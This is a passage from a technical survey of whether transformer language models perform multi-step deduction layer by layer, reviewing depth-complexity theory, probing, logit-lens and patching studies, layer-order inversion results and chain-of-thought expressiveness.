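Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, proved that a transformer can do this for any graph. Their construction records, for every pair of nodes, whether a path of at most 2<sup>*r*</sup> edges connects them after round *r*. In the next round it marks a pair (*i*, *j*) as connected if some node *m* satisfies

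path(*i*, *m*) and path(*m*, *j*)

Each round uses two layers, and the whole network needs 18 + 2⌈log₂ *n*⌉ layers for *n* nodes. That makes 26 layers for the nine nodes of the chain above, so the construction saves no layers on short chains. It helps on longer ones because doubling the number of nodes adds only two layers, and 32 layers are enough for 128 nodes. The construction also needs *n*³ blank tokens as working space, about two million for 128 nodes.

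Pan and colleagues say that a model's layer count strictly limits the number of reasoning steps it can take internally. Merrill and Sabharwal agree that there is a limit, since under standard conjectures no fixed number of layers can handle graphs of every size. But the limit can grow exponentially with the number of layers.

Training can find such solutions. In *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) trained models to repeat one operation *k* times on a string of symbols: find the previous occurrence of the current symbol and move to the symbol after it. They proved that ⌊log₂ *k*⌋ + 2 layers are enough. Trained models with four layers did well up to *k* = 4, those with five up to 8 and those with six up to 16, and their attention patterns closely resembled the construction in the proof. The tree model also has six layers, but its backward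 search from the goal covers only five edges.

The 2024 paper *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* studies a task closer to deduction. A six-layer model learned to find paths in graphs by storing, for each node, the set of nodes reachable from it, and merging these sets from layer to layer. Training went similarly when the edges were rules like "If Alice is a mammal, then Alice has fur". However, the task became harder to learn as the graphs grew, and adding parameters did not solve this.

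The form of the facts may explain why the multi-hop model did not join links. Joining A → C to C → E produces A → E, which takes no more room to store than either part. Joining "instructor of" to "teacher of" produces a table with an entry for every person it might apply to, whereas a model that starts from Jennifer needs to hold only one person at a time.

### What a probe would find

If the model works forwards, a probe for what follows from A would decode B, C, D and the rest one round after another. If it works backwards, that probe would decode nothing new until the last round, but a probe for what leads to I would decode H first, then G, then F.

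If the model joins every pair of neighbouring stretches, the probe finds C after round 1, D and E after round 2, and F, G, H and I after round 3. Deeper conclusions still never appear before shallower ones, but the number of rounds no longer equals the number of steps. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) makes the related prediction that probes for a changing state should improve exponentially with layers in models that track the state by this kind of method.

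Alternatively, the model could make only the joins listed in the table and reach I without connecting A to D, F, G or H. If a probe failed to find those four conclusions, a researcher might infer that the model had guessed, even though it had completed a valid derivation.

ProofWriter's proofs are too short to distinguish these schemes well. For conclusions one to five links away, following the chain takes 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 rounds, while joining takes 0, 1, 2, 2 and 3. In a 40-layer network, where a round may take more than one layer, noise in the probes could easily hide that difference. Proofs of 8 and 16 steps would separate the schemes much better.

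### Rules with several conditions

The two main tasks require little of the search that deduction involves. In the tree, every node has one parent and a path to the goal always exists. In the multi-hop questions, the wording specifies which relation to apply at each hop. A ProofWriter theory, by contrast, may contain several rules with the same conclusion, and some statements have no proof, so a model has to rule out alternatives as well as follow a chain.

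Another problem is that rules with several conditions are harder to join. In Fiona's theory, "nice" requires both "green" and "red", and "red" follows from "smart". Joining these two rules gives "if green and smart, then nice". Since "smart" requires "green" and "young", another join gives "if green and young, then nice". The list of conditions stays short here only because "green" repeats. If every rule has two conditions and each condition needs its own derivation, a joined rule that spans *d* steps can have 2<sup>*d*</sup> conditions, or 32 for a proof of depth 5.

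Merrill and Sabharwal point to a theoretical limit of the same kind. A logarithmic number of layers can't settle every set of Horn clauses (rules with any number of conditions and at most one conclusion) unless the complexity classes NC and P are equal. Most theorists doubt that they are equal, which would mean that parallel processing could drastically speed up every problem that computers can solve in a reasonable time. ProofWriter theories without negation consist of Horn clauses.

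The limit applies to the hardest cases as theories grow without bound, so a model could still combine some of the steps in a five-step proof. But long proofs that rely on several conditions at once probably have no general equivalent of the three-round solution. The layer count would then have to grow faster than the logarithm of proof depth.

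## Pretrained models on family relations: more layers for longer chains?

A network trained only on chains can devote all its layers to them. A model pretrained on ordinary text uses the same layers to predict every kind of word, and researchers disagree about whether it uses more of them when a problem takes more steps. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, found no sign that it does. Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026), in *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?*, found some signs, mostly in larger models, using family stories whose answer is a single word. (In both titles "depth" refers to layers, not to proof depth.)

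### What the later layers add

Csordás and colleagues worked mainly with Llama 3.1 70B and ten problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths questions. They divided the size of the update each layer adds to the hidden state by the size of that state. This ratio dropped sharply around the middle of the network and rose again only in the last few layers. The drop is weak evidence by itself, because hidden states grow from layer to layer, so an update of the same size becomes a smaller share. But the direction of the updates changed at the same point. In much of the first half, they tended to point against the existing state, which the researchers interpret as erasing information. In the second half, they pointed along it, which strengthens what is already there.

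*Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* also reports experiments that skip one layer at a time. Skipping a layer in the second half of the model barely changed what it computed at later tokens, although it still affected the token being predicted. The paper concludes that the second half mostly adjusts next-token probabilities instead of producing results that the model can reuse. The smaller Qwen3 models behaved similarly, but Qwen3 32B seemed to start combining information from earlier tokens only at around layer 40. The conference version adds the OLMo 2 models.

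Layers can still depend on each other. Kim and Lim (2026), in *Functional Depth Is Learned*, switched neighbouring layers on and off in every combination to isolate the part of an update that appears only when all of them are on. In Pythia-6.9B, this joint part grew during pretraining from 0.30 to 0.54 times the size of the last layer's update for pairs of layers, and from 0.02 to 1.40 times for groups of six. In the smaller Pythia-410M, the joint part became concentrated in the earlier layers, which is consistent with a weaker second half.

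That weakness may come from the usual way of training. *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* reports that models use their layers better if they start training with few layers and gradually gain more in the middle of the network.

### Do harder problems shift the work upwards?

Csordás and colleagues combined their layer-skipping results into a depth score:

*d* = Σ *l* · *e<sub>l</sub>* / Σ *e<sub>l</sub>*

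where *e<sub>l</sub>* measures how much skipping layer *l* affects later tokens. In a four-layer network with effects of 4, 3, 2 and 1, the score is 20/10 = 2.0. If all four layers mattered equally, it would be 2.5. A model that relies more on its upper layers for harder problems should therefore get a higher score on them.

The score stayed flat as problems from the MATH dataset got harder and as questions in MQuAKE, which chain facts from memory, required more hops. The researchers used 20 examples for each level and found the same for Llama 3.1 8B and three Qwen3 models.

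In another test, they replaced one token's hidden state with an average, uninformative one and looked for the last layer where this still changed the answer. In an arithmetic example, every part of the calculation mattered until about the middle of the network, and later steps didn't need later layers. They infer that the models do not break a problem into subproblems, solve those and combine the results. But a model that joins neighbouring steps in parallel would show only a small shift, which 20 examples per level could easily miss.

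Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, extended the comparison to Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They looked for the layer where a model switches from building features to refining its prediction, using three definitions. The first is the layer where updates change from pointing against the hidden state to pointing along it. The other two use the logit lens. The second is the layer where the difference between the intermediate and final predictions falls below half its maximum, and the third is the layer where the overlap between the intermediate and final top five tokens first exceeds 0.3. They applied all three to HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation of a text), GSM8K and AIME24 (a high-school maths contest).

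| Model and measure | HellaSwag | GSM8K | AIME24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B (48 layers), direction of updates | 27 | 30 | 30 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, difference from final prediction | 40 | 40 | 42 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, overlap of top five tokens | 45 | 45 | 45 |
| Qwen2.5-32B (64 layers), direction of updates | 43 | 46 | 46 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, difference from final prediction | 60 | 57 | 59 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, overlap of top five tokens | 61 | 59 | 60 |

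Hu and colleagues conclude that the models don't use more layers for harder tasks. The direction measure places the switch three layers later for maths than for HellaSwag in both models, but the other measures show no consistent increase. They are also unstable, as Hu and colleagues acknowledge. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the second measure puts the switch at layer 20 on HellaSwag, layer 1 on GSM8K and layer 24 on AIME24. The three tasks also differ in far more than the number of reasoning steps, so they are a poor test of whether extra steps need extra layers.

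### Stories with a one-word answer

Curth and colleagues controlled the number of steps with CLUTRR, a program that generates family stories. In one 5-hop story, Stella is Kenneth's wife, Gregory is Stella's son, Jim is Gregory's son, Adrian is Jim's brother, and Juan is Adrian's brother. The text ends "Therefore, Juan is Kenneth's", and the next word should be "grandson". They generated 100 stories for each length from 2 to 10 hops and kept only relations that are a single token in the models' vocabularies, which left 14 possible answers.

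The prompt contains all the facts, as in ProofWriter, but not the rules. The model has to have learned in pretraining that a wife's son is a son and that a son's son is a grandson. It also has to answer directly.

A story requires less deduction than its number of hops suggests. Adding a brother or sister to the chain usually doesn't change the answer. In Kenneth's story, Jim is already Kenneth's grandson before the last two hops, which only add more grandsons. The family trees cover just three generations, so long chains need many sibling hops. A model could also cover ten hops in four rounds by joining neighbouring relations.

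### When the answer becomes readable

The first readout is the logit lens, applied to the last token of the prompt. At each layer, Curth and colleagues measured the total probability it gave to the 14 family words and checked whether the top word was correct.

In all the pretrained models, the lens gave family words a very high probability from around two-thirds of the way through the layers. This happened earliest in Phi-4 and latest in the Qwen2.5 models. The high probability shows only that the model has identified the kind of word that comes next. Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, found a similar pattern on questions with fixed options. The valid options became the highest-ranked words in the first half of the network, and the later layers chose between them. When Pythia-6.9B classified texts as positive or negative, "positive" ranked highest on average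 until the last layer, regardless of the final answer.

Whether longer chains took more layers depended on model size. In most of the smaller models, accuracy began to rise at the same layer for every chain length and remained poor. In Phi-4-Reasoning, Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy began to rise several layers earlier for short chains than for long ones.

The smaller models may show no difference because they can barely do the task. In *Physics of Language Models* (2026), models had to follow one link and then look up a birth year, which is about the simplest possible two-hop question. Even with 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens of training, they showed only the first signs of the ability. If a model is guessing at every story length, the layer where its guess appears is not evidence of how it would handle a longer deduction.

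Some of the delay in the larger models could come from processing longer text. The stories contain only the chain, so a 10-hop story has ten sentences of facts and a 2-hop story has two. The total probability of family words also rose later for long chains, although recognising that a family word comes next requires no deduction. Padding the 2-hop stories with irrelevant sentences to the length of the 10-hop ones would separate the effect of length from that of deduction, but Curth and colleagues used only stories without distractions.

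The most striking result came from Phi-4-Reasoning, whose accuracy on 10-hop stories reached about 50% in the middle layers, then fell to 10% at the output. With 100 stories, the margin of error on the higher figure is about ten points, so chance can't explain the drop. Guessing evenly among the seven words that match the person's gender would score 14%, though favouring common answers could raise that. At the output, the model's top token was often a blank line, as in a fill-in-the-blank exercise. Curth and colleagues suspect that later training on a particular format was partly responsible. Because the middle layers held more correct answers than the output, a wrong answer at the output does not show that the deduction failed.

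The plain logit lens makes models harder to compare, because an early layer may hold the answer in a form that the output step can't decode. Gupta and colleagues therefore used a tuned lens, which learns a correction for each layer. Curth and colleagues preferred the plain lens because they wanted to know how close a state was to a readable answer, not what later layers could turn it into. Comparing short and long chains within one model avoids much of the problem, since the output step stays the same.

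### Following a changed relation

The second readout is activation patching, which tracks when a piece of information reaches the last token. Suppose Paul is John's brother, Simon is Paul's brother and Mark is Simon's brother, so that Mark is also John's brother. If Simon is Paul's father instead, Mark becomes John's uncle. Curth and colleagues changed one word in this way, patched single hidden states from the original story into the changed one, and measured the effect with

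recovery = (*D*<sub>patched</sub> − *D*<sub>changed</sub>) / (*D*<sub>original</sub> − *D*<sub>changed</sub>)

where *D* is the model's score for its original answer minus its score for the new one, and negative results count as zero. If *D* is 4 in the original story and −2 in the changed one, a patch that makes the two answers equally likely has a recovery of 2/6, or 0.33.

Patching the changed word before the first layer fully restores the original answer. Recovery at that word falls once its information has spread to other tokens. At the last token, recovery rises as the information arrives, and it reaches 1 when no later layer adds contradictory information. The model moves the information in the layers in between.

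In longer stories, recovery at the changed word generally began to fall at an earlier layer, especially for relations in the middle of the chain. Recovery at the last token also began to rise earlier on average. In GPT-2 Large, however, information left the changed word no earlier in longer stories and reached the last token later.

Curth and colleagues conclude that the models use more layers to combine information when chains are longer. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that they start earlier. If the information both leaves and arrives earlier, the transfer may have moved to lower layers without using more of them. In stories with a wider mix of relations, the information again left earlier but did not arrive earlier.

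The stories used in the main patching test are especially simple. Before the change, they contain only brothers and sisters, so only the changed word can alter the answer. A model could do well by noticing the word that differs from the others. The samples were also small, with about 30 stories, sometimes fewer, per combination of model and length, because the researchers could use only stories where the change altered the model's prediction. They did not require either prediction to be correct.

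### Finetuning on the stories

The results were clearer when Curth and colleagues finetuned GPT-2 and Pythia models on 1,000 stories, training only on the answer word. They renamed everyone "Person1", "Person2" and so on to keep the models from memorising families. They finetuned one version by updating all the weights and another with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and learns small corrections to them, here only in the attention parts.

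Both the fully finetuned models and the LoRA models learned to solve stories of the lengths they had trained on. For longer chains, the answer became readable at later layers in the fully finetuned models, especially the larger ones, but not in the LoRA models. Patching showed that in both versions, information started moving at earlier layers and finished at later ones when chains were longer. This is direct evidence that the transfer takes more layers, unlike the pretrained models' earlier start.

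The fully finetuned models also combined relations before they reached the question. Information about early relations moved into the hidden states of later family words, much as forward chaining uses earlier conclusions in later steps. At the last token, information about the relations arrived in reverse order, starting with the final relation. This order is consistent with a model working backwards from the end of the story, but it may also arise because nearby words are easier to pick up.

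Alongside these gains, full finetuning left GPT-2 Large unable to predict ordinary language. It raised the model's perplexity on Wikipedia text, where lower is better, from 15.6 to above 1,000, while LoRA raised it only to 15.7. The fully finetuned models also lost accuracy on stories of 11 to 15 hops, while the LoRA models did not. Curth and colleagues suggest that a model that already uses all its layers for ten hops has none left for more.

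Csordás and colleagues had less success with finetuning. After they trained Llama 3.2 3B on arithmetic, its later layers at first seemed to matter more, but in individual examples the change affected only the last one or two tokens before the answer. Training on the answers alone made no difference, although small models they trained from scratch did use later layers for later steps. They finetuned with one-tenth of the learning rate that Curth and colleagues used, which may have changed the original model less.

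### Why the two groups can both be right

Both groups tested Llama 3.1 8B, so the choice of models doesn't explain the disagreement. Llama's depth score stayed flat as the number of hops in MQuAKE questions increased, but the model settled on answers for short family stories several layers earlier than for long ones.

The studies combined different numbers of tokens. Hu and colleagues averaged over whole answers, in which most tokens may need little reasoning. Gupta and colleagues found that when Pythia-6.9B recalls a three-token fact, the first token appears at around layer 27, the second at layer 20 and the third at layer 12, because the first makes the others easier to predict. If a harder question delayed only the first token by three layers, the average would rise by one layer over three tokens, but by only 0.03 layers over a 100-token solution, which is too little to notice.

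The studies also measure different things. Csordás and colleagues' depth score measures a layer's effect on later tokens, so it leaves out computation that affects only the token being predicted, which is where the model has to produce its answer in the family stories. Measures of update size include this computation, but they don't show at which layer the answer becomes readable. A layer could make equally large updates for short and long chains even if the answer became readable at different layers.

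Curth and colleagues checked this by applying the older measures to their own stories. Later layers again contributed less in most pretrained models, which supports the sceptics' description of the network. The differences between short and long chains were small and inconsistent, even in models where the logit lens had shown a delay. So the flat results of Csordás and Hu don't rule out a delay in the answer, but they are evidence against a large shift of the model's overall computation into later layers.

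The studies also covered different model sizes. Curth and colleagues tested no models above 14 billion parameters because patching requires a separate run for every token and layer. The delay appeared only in some of their larger models, so it might be stronger in models above that size. Csordás and colleagues computed depth scores for Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B, but not on a task that isolates one answer token.

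### A later answer and an ordered proof

Even a delay that survived every control would not be enough evidence for the layer-by-layer hypothesis. In Kenneth's story, a model that worked forwards would first establish that Gregory is his son, then that Jim is his grandson, and then that Adrian and Juan are also his grandsons. Curth and colleagues looked only for Juan's relation to Kenneth. They did not test whether "Gregory is Kenneth's son" became readable before "Jim is Kenneth's grandson", or whether the model represented either fact.

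The final answer could appear at a later layer for reasons unrelated to intermediate conclusions. The model might receive all the relations at about the same layer but take longer to settle on a word because several fit almost equally well. *Think Deep, Not Just Long* (2026) treats late settling as a sign that a model is thinking harder about a token, but close competition between words would also cause it.

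Patching shows when the word "father" begins to affect the answer, but it also doesn't show whether the model has used the word to work out that Simon is John's father. To test for an ordered proof, one would have to read Kenneth's relation to each person at every layer and then alter those intermediate relations. One can't assume the steps occur in order, because *Layer-Order Inversion* reports reversals on factual chains.

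## Llama 3 on factual chains: answers that appear before intermediate steps

In *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026), Liu and colleagues tested the order of intermediate steps using two- to four-hop questions that require the model to chain facts from memory. On 4-hop questions in Llama 3 8B, the entities in the chain became readable at the end of the prompt in exactly the reverse of the expected order, with the final answer first. This is the most direct evidence against the layer-by-layer hypothesis, but the result depends heavily on the prompt position examined and the criterion for a successful readout.

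A 4-hop question might be "The capital of the country of citizenship of the spouse of the performer of Imagine is". A model that takes one hop at a time has to recall John Lennon, then Yoko Ono, then Japan, then Tokyo. None of these names is in the prompt. The two most important positions are the subject token, at the end of "Imagine", and the last token, "is", where the model produces its answer.

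*Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) gives the usual account of how models answer 2-hop questions. It studied six models and concluded that early layers identify the bridge entity at the subject token, middle layers move it to the last token, and later layers use it to retrieve the answer. In Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers, the bridge became readable at the subject token at layer 8.9 on average, and the answer became readable at the last token at layer 13.5.

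### Letting the model describe a hidden state

Both studies identify the entities encoded in hidden states with a method from *Patchscopes* (2024). The researcher runs the question and saves one hidden state. A second prompt lists three names, each followed by a short description (Syria, for example, is described as a country in the Middle East), and ends with a placeholder, "x". The researcher replaces the placeholder's hidden state with the saved one and lets the model continue. If the model starts to describe John Lennon, the saved state counts as encoding him. The method needs no training, and unlike the logit lens it can produce names several tokens long.

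The best layer of the second run for inserting the saved state isn't known in advance, so Biran and colleagues tried every layer and sampled three continuations at each, which gives 96 attempts per saved state in a 32-layer model. They counted an entity as readable from a saved state if at least one attempt succeeded. Liu and colleagues followed this procedure and recorded the earliest layer at which each entity could be read.

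### The reversed order

The table gives the average earliest layer for 4-hop questions. The readout can produce nearly random text from shallow-layer states, and that text may name a well-known country or city by chance. Liu and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with only the 10% of outputs most similar to the question, chosen either across the whole dataset or separately for each question.

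| Model and outputs used | First entity, subject token | First entity, last token | Second entity, last token | Third entity, last token | Answer, last token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, all | 5.6 | 19.4 | 13.2 | 6.1 | 4.2 |
| Llama 3 8B, top 10% of dataset | 5.9 | 21.0 | 15.4 | 7.0 | 5.8 |
| Llama 3 8B, top 10% per question | 5.9 | 20.9 | 16.1 | 8.0 | 5.1 |
| GPT-J, top 10% of dataset | 4.9 | 13.0 | 12.2 | 11.7 | 11.9 |
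| GPT-J, top 10% per question | 4.6 | 13.0 | 12.5 | 11.2 | 11.6 |

In the Lennon example, going by Llama's averages, the answer, Tokyo, would appear at around layer 4 of the last token and John Lennon at around layer 19. GPT-J, an older model with 6 billion parameters, shows this reversal only faintly at four hops. It is clearer at three hops, where the answer appears at about layer 6.5 in the filtered results and the two intermediate entities at layer 11.7 or higher.

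The reversal at the last token is weaker evidence against the usual account than it appears. A model that has identified John Lennon at "Imagine" doesn't need to copy his name to "is" before it answers. It could also do the later lookups at the subject token, or pass on information about Lennon that the readout can't turn into his name. The results of Biran and colleagues already included a small reversal at the last token of Llama 3 8B, where the bridge became readable at layer 14.3, slightly after the answer. Two of their other models showed the same order. Their evidence that the bridge comes before the answer is from the subject token.

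A fairer test compares the answer at the last token with the first entity at the subject token. These are the averages when the filter is applied to each question:

| Hops | Llama 3 8B, first entity | Llama 3 8B, answer | GPT-J, first entity | GPT-J, answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.4 | 11.5 | 4.9 | 9.5 |
| 3 | 4.7 | 7.4 | 4.4 | 6.5 |
| 4 | 5.9 | 5.1 | 4.6 | 11.6 |

Llama at four hops is the only case where the answer appears before the first entity, and it does so by less than one layer. The lead is 1.4 layers without the filter and 0.2 when the filter covers the whole dataset, so the evidence that Llama has the answer before it takes the first step is weak. The evidence is stronger that the answer appears far too early for a model that takes four steps in successive layers. If the first entity appears at layer 5.9, three further lookups can hardly have finished by layer 5.1.

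### Broad recall, then selection

Liu and colleagues explain the pattern as recall followed by selection. In shallow layers, the MLPs, which process each token separately, recall many entities that fit the context, including ones from late in the chain. In deeper layers, attention selects what is relevant to the answer. At the subject token, recall tends to move from earlier hops to later ones with depth. At the last token, the model has the whole question as context and can recall a likely answer without first recalling everything that leads to it.

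They write the probability of the answer *e<sub>n</sub>* to a question *x* as a sum over possible reasoning paths π:

P(*e<sub>n</sub>* | *x*) = Σ<sub>π</sub> P(π | *x*) · P(*e<sub>n</sub>* | π, *x*)

One path takes the hops in order and succeeds only if every hop does, while another recalls the answer directly. For example, if the ordered path has a weight of 0.7 and each hop succeeds with probability 0.8, it contributes 0.7 × 0.8² ≈ 0.45 with two hops. If direct recall has a weight of 0.3 and succeeds half the time, it contributes 0.15, a quarter of the total. With four hops, the ordered path contributes only 0.29, and direct recall's share rises to about a third. This would explain why the reversal gets stronger as chains get longer. But an equation of this form holds for any set of paths, so it fits almost any result until someone measures the weights.

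The interventions give mixed support. Liu and colleagues replaced selected activations in a normal run with corrupted ones and measured the effect on the answer. In GPT-J, corrupting shallow layers at the last token did more harm than corrupting activations at the subject token, and the difference grew with chain length. In Llama 3 8B, corruption at the last token did much less harm than at the subject token. Disrupting attention in deep layers at the last token also had clear effects, which grew with the number of hops.

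These results fit poorly with the readouts, because Llama has the more striking early answer at four hops but depends less on the states where that answer appears. Liu and colleagues call the early signal "intuition-like" and suggest that it can bias the final choice without changing the reasoning that leads there. Since each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, nothing at the last token can affect the subject token, where an ordered chain of lookups could be running at the same time.

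*Encoded Early, Used Late* (2026) reports a clearer case, in which a model infers how expert its conversation partner is. A probe read the partner's expertise best at layer 8, but intervening there had no effect on the output, and the information began to affect the output only near layer 36. Llama's early answer could also be present before it is used. Testing this would require replacing only the part of the last token's state that carries "Tokyo", since general damage to that state also disrupts other information in it.

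An experiment by Biran and colleagues fits both accounts. They took 2-hop questions that a model got wrong although it could recall both facts, and copied a hidden state from a later layer back into an earlier one at the same token. In Llama 3 8B, copying at the subject token corrected 39% of the answers, and copying at the last token corrected 47%. Biran and colleagues infer that the model had resolved the bridge too late, after the layers that hold the second fact. Liu and colleagues say that the copied state strengthens recall in the shallow layers. The success criterion is also lenient, because a question counts as corrected if copying works for any of up to 496 pairs of layers.

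### What an early hit can mean

Each hidden state gets 96 attempts, so one can name the right entity by luck. If each attempt independently had a 1% chance of doing so, at least one would succeed 62% of the time.

Chance matches alone could produce a reversal if answers are easier to guess than intermediate entities. Suppose the answer and the first entity both actually become readable at layer 15 in each of 100 questions. Suppose the readout also matches the answer by chance at layer 3 in 60 questions, because the answer is often a well-known country or city, but matches the first entity by chance at that layer in only 10. The average earliest layer is then 7.8 for the answer and 13.8 for the first entity.

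Averaging only over successful readouts is also a problem because the averages for two entities can come from different questions. In Biran and colleagues' results for Llama 3 8B, the readout found the answer at the last token in 74% of correctly answered questions but found the bridge there in only 37%. If the readout usually misses an entity, a few unusual cases could make its average very early or very late.

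Liu and colleagues dealt with this second problem by comparing the first entity and the answer within the same question, using only questions where both were readable:

| Hops | Questions | Answer readable first | Answer first or at the same layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 258 | 37.2% | 42.6% |
| 3 | 185 | 46.0% | 58.9% |
| 4 | 116 | 69.8% | 80.2% |

The reversal is therefore not an artefact of averaging over different questions, but it could still come from luck. In the example with 100 questions, the answer would come first in 54% of them if the accidents were independent. The similarity filters are only a limited safeguard, since a wrong guess about a country still resembles a question about a country. However, entities from later hops were harder to read in shallow layers when the model got the question wrong, which is evidence against luck as the whole explanation. Accidents should be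 about as common in those questions as in the ones the model got right, unless their answers are more obscure.

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of readout in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* They trained Llama 3.1 8B on biographies of invented people, then had an unmodified copy describe the trained model's hidden states. When the people had ordinary attributes assigned at random, the readout still named the right favourite sport 24% of the time and the right board game 27%. The researchers attribute this to the small number of possible answers combined with the many attempts.

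They also found that the readout can draw on knowledge that the inspected model doesn't have. When only the describing model had learned the facts about the invented people, it produced the right attribute in 24% to 50% of cases. Liu and colleagues use the same model for both roles, which avoids a mismatch in knowledge, but the second run still adds computation. A state saved at layer 4 and inserted near the bottom of the second run passes through almost the whole network again. If that state holds a rough summary of the question, the second run may produce the answer, Tokyo. "Readable at layer 4" would then mean that layer 4 contains enough for the rest of the network to work out the answer.

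### Recall without the intermediate steps

An answer that appears at layer 4 could also come from a learned association between the question's wording and its answer. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues give the example "Which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born?" A model may have seen her name near "United States" often enough to answer without knowing the year. To prevent this, they left out questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together in training. Pan and colleagues describe related work with the same readout, in which the bridge appeared in the hidden states when the model genuinely reasoned in two steps but not on questions prone to shortcuts.

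Biran and colleagues used a different filter, removing any question the model could still answer without the subject ("The spouse of the performer is") or without the first relation ("The spouse of Imagine is"). For Llama 3 8B, this left 71,569 of 82,020 questions. This filter catches associations strong enough to determine the output, but a much weaker association could produce a single hit in 96 attempts. A better control would apply the readout to the shortened questions. If Tokyo were still readable at layer 4 without "Imagine" in the prompt, the early answer would not depend on the chain.

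Answers that appear before intermediate steps do not necessarily contradict Liu and colleagues' account, which includes direct recall and explains shortcuts as cases where the model relies on it to choose the answer. On this account, an early answer shows that the model has a candidate, but is weak evidence about whether or how the model checks it.

### Later studies of two-hop questions

Most research published since January 2026 keeps the bridge-first account. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) finds strong evidence of the bridge at the first relation's token by layer 5, and the answer becomes more probable at the second relation's token only later. According to *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026), the second hop starts reading the bridge at layer 10 in Qwen2.5. *Bridge Routing Heads* (2026) builds on Biran and colleagues' finding and reports that amplifying certain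 attention heads that carry the bridge onward can correct wrong answers.

*Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026) traced which components of GPT-2 Large mattered for 100 two-hop questions. MLPs dominated in layers 0 to 10, which the paper associates with retrieving the first fact. Another group of MLPs mattered around layers 17 to 22, and both attention heads and MLPs were active in layers 29 to 35. This pattern of early retrieval followed by later routing fits both Biran and colleagues' account and Liu and colleagues' account.

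These studies focus on two-hop questions, and in most of those Liu and colleagues also found that the bridge appeared before the answer. No one seems to have independently replicated the four-hop results yet, and Liu and colleagues tested no model larger than 8 billion parameters.

### Chains whose answer can't be recalled

ProofWriter's theories are random, which removes the most obvious source of an early answer, broad recall of facts. If such recall explains why answers appear before intermediate steps in factual chains, this reversal should disappear, or at least take another form, on ProofWriter.

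*Context Is King* (2026) suggests how much recall may contribute. Models had to move one to six steps through the days of the week and answer directly, using either the normal order or a scrambled order given in the prompt. The more capable models, including Gemma 31B and Qwen 27B, stayed near perfect on the normal order at every length, but their accuracy on the scrambled order fell sharply from two steps onwards. A model may remember that Friday comes three days after Tuesday, but it has to follow the scrambled order link by link. The comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because the familiar order interferes with the scrambled one. ProofWriter's attributes have no familiar order to cause such interference.

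Yao and colleagues trained a model from scratch on data about invented people, and it completed the hops in successive layers. This is the closest evidence on the order of steps when a model can't rely on familiar associations. But their model had learned to do little else, so the result doesn't establish how Llama orders its steps.

Liu and colleagues' readout would be hard to use for this purpose. It scored zero in every category when Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues made up the attributes as well as the people, although the inspected model had learned the facts. On ProofWriter, it could easily name the right attribute by accident in 96 attempts, because "red" and "nice" are ordinary words and Fiona's theory has only seven attributes. A linear probe for whether each statement is provable would avoid both problems. If the probe detected "Fiona is nice" before "Fiona is red" in theories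 where no cue in the text reveals the answer, broad recall from pretraining could not explain that order.

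## Chain of thought: writing steps down to get past the limit of one pass

A model that answers directly has to finish every deduction in one pass through its layers. With a fixed number of layers, it almost certainly can't do this for some sets of rules, however much it is trained. Writing down intermediate conclusions removes this limit in principle. It also makes probes harder to interpret, because a probe can then pick up a conclusion from text the model has already written.

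### Why one pass is not enough

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, established the limit by comparing transformers with circuits. They studied transformers that have the same number of layers for every input length and whose internal numbers have at most about log *n* bits for an input of *n* tokens. They proved that any such transformer can be reproduced by a threshold circuit, whose gates check whether at least, or at most, *k* of their inputs are on. The number of gates grows no faster than a polynomial in *n*, and the longest path through them has a fixed length. The problems that such circuits can solve form the class TC⁰.

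Horn-clause satisfiability is the problem of deciding whether a set of Horn clauses is free of contradictions, which forward chaining can do. To test whether Fiona is nice, one adds the clause "Fiona is not nice" and checks whether the rules now lead to a contradiction. The problem is P-complete, which means that a simple procedure can translate any problem solvable in polynomial time (the class P) into a Horn-clause problem. If a transformer with a fixed layer count could solve every Horn-clause problem in one pass, TC⁰ would equal P. Most theorists believe the classes differ, though no one has proved it.

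The theorem is about solving every input exactly as inputs grow without bound. It doesn't give a proof depth at which a 40-layer model must fail, or rule out a perfect score on ProofWriter. It also doesn't cover models that read their own output.

More precise arithmetic would not help. *Transformers in Uniform TC0* (2024) extends the bound to precision far beyond practical levels. Real models use 16 or 32 bits per number, regardless of input length. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proves that transformers with constant precision stay within AC⁰, a smaller class whose circuits can't determine whether most of their input bits are 1.

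### What written steps add

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how a transformer's power grows with the number of tokens it writes before it answers:

| Tokens written for an input of length *n* | Problems the transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log *n* | Only problems solvable with about log *n* bits of memory |
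| About *n* | All problems that require tracking one of a fixed number of states, and possibly some others |
| Any polynomial in *n* | Exactly the problems in P, including every Horn-clause problem |

Writing a few tokens adds little, and under standard conjectures, a logarithmic number is still not enough for Horn clauses. In the proof for longer chains of thought, the transformer simulates a general-purpose computer and writes one token for each step.

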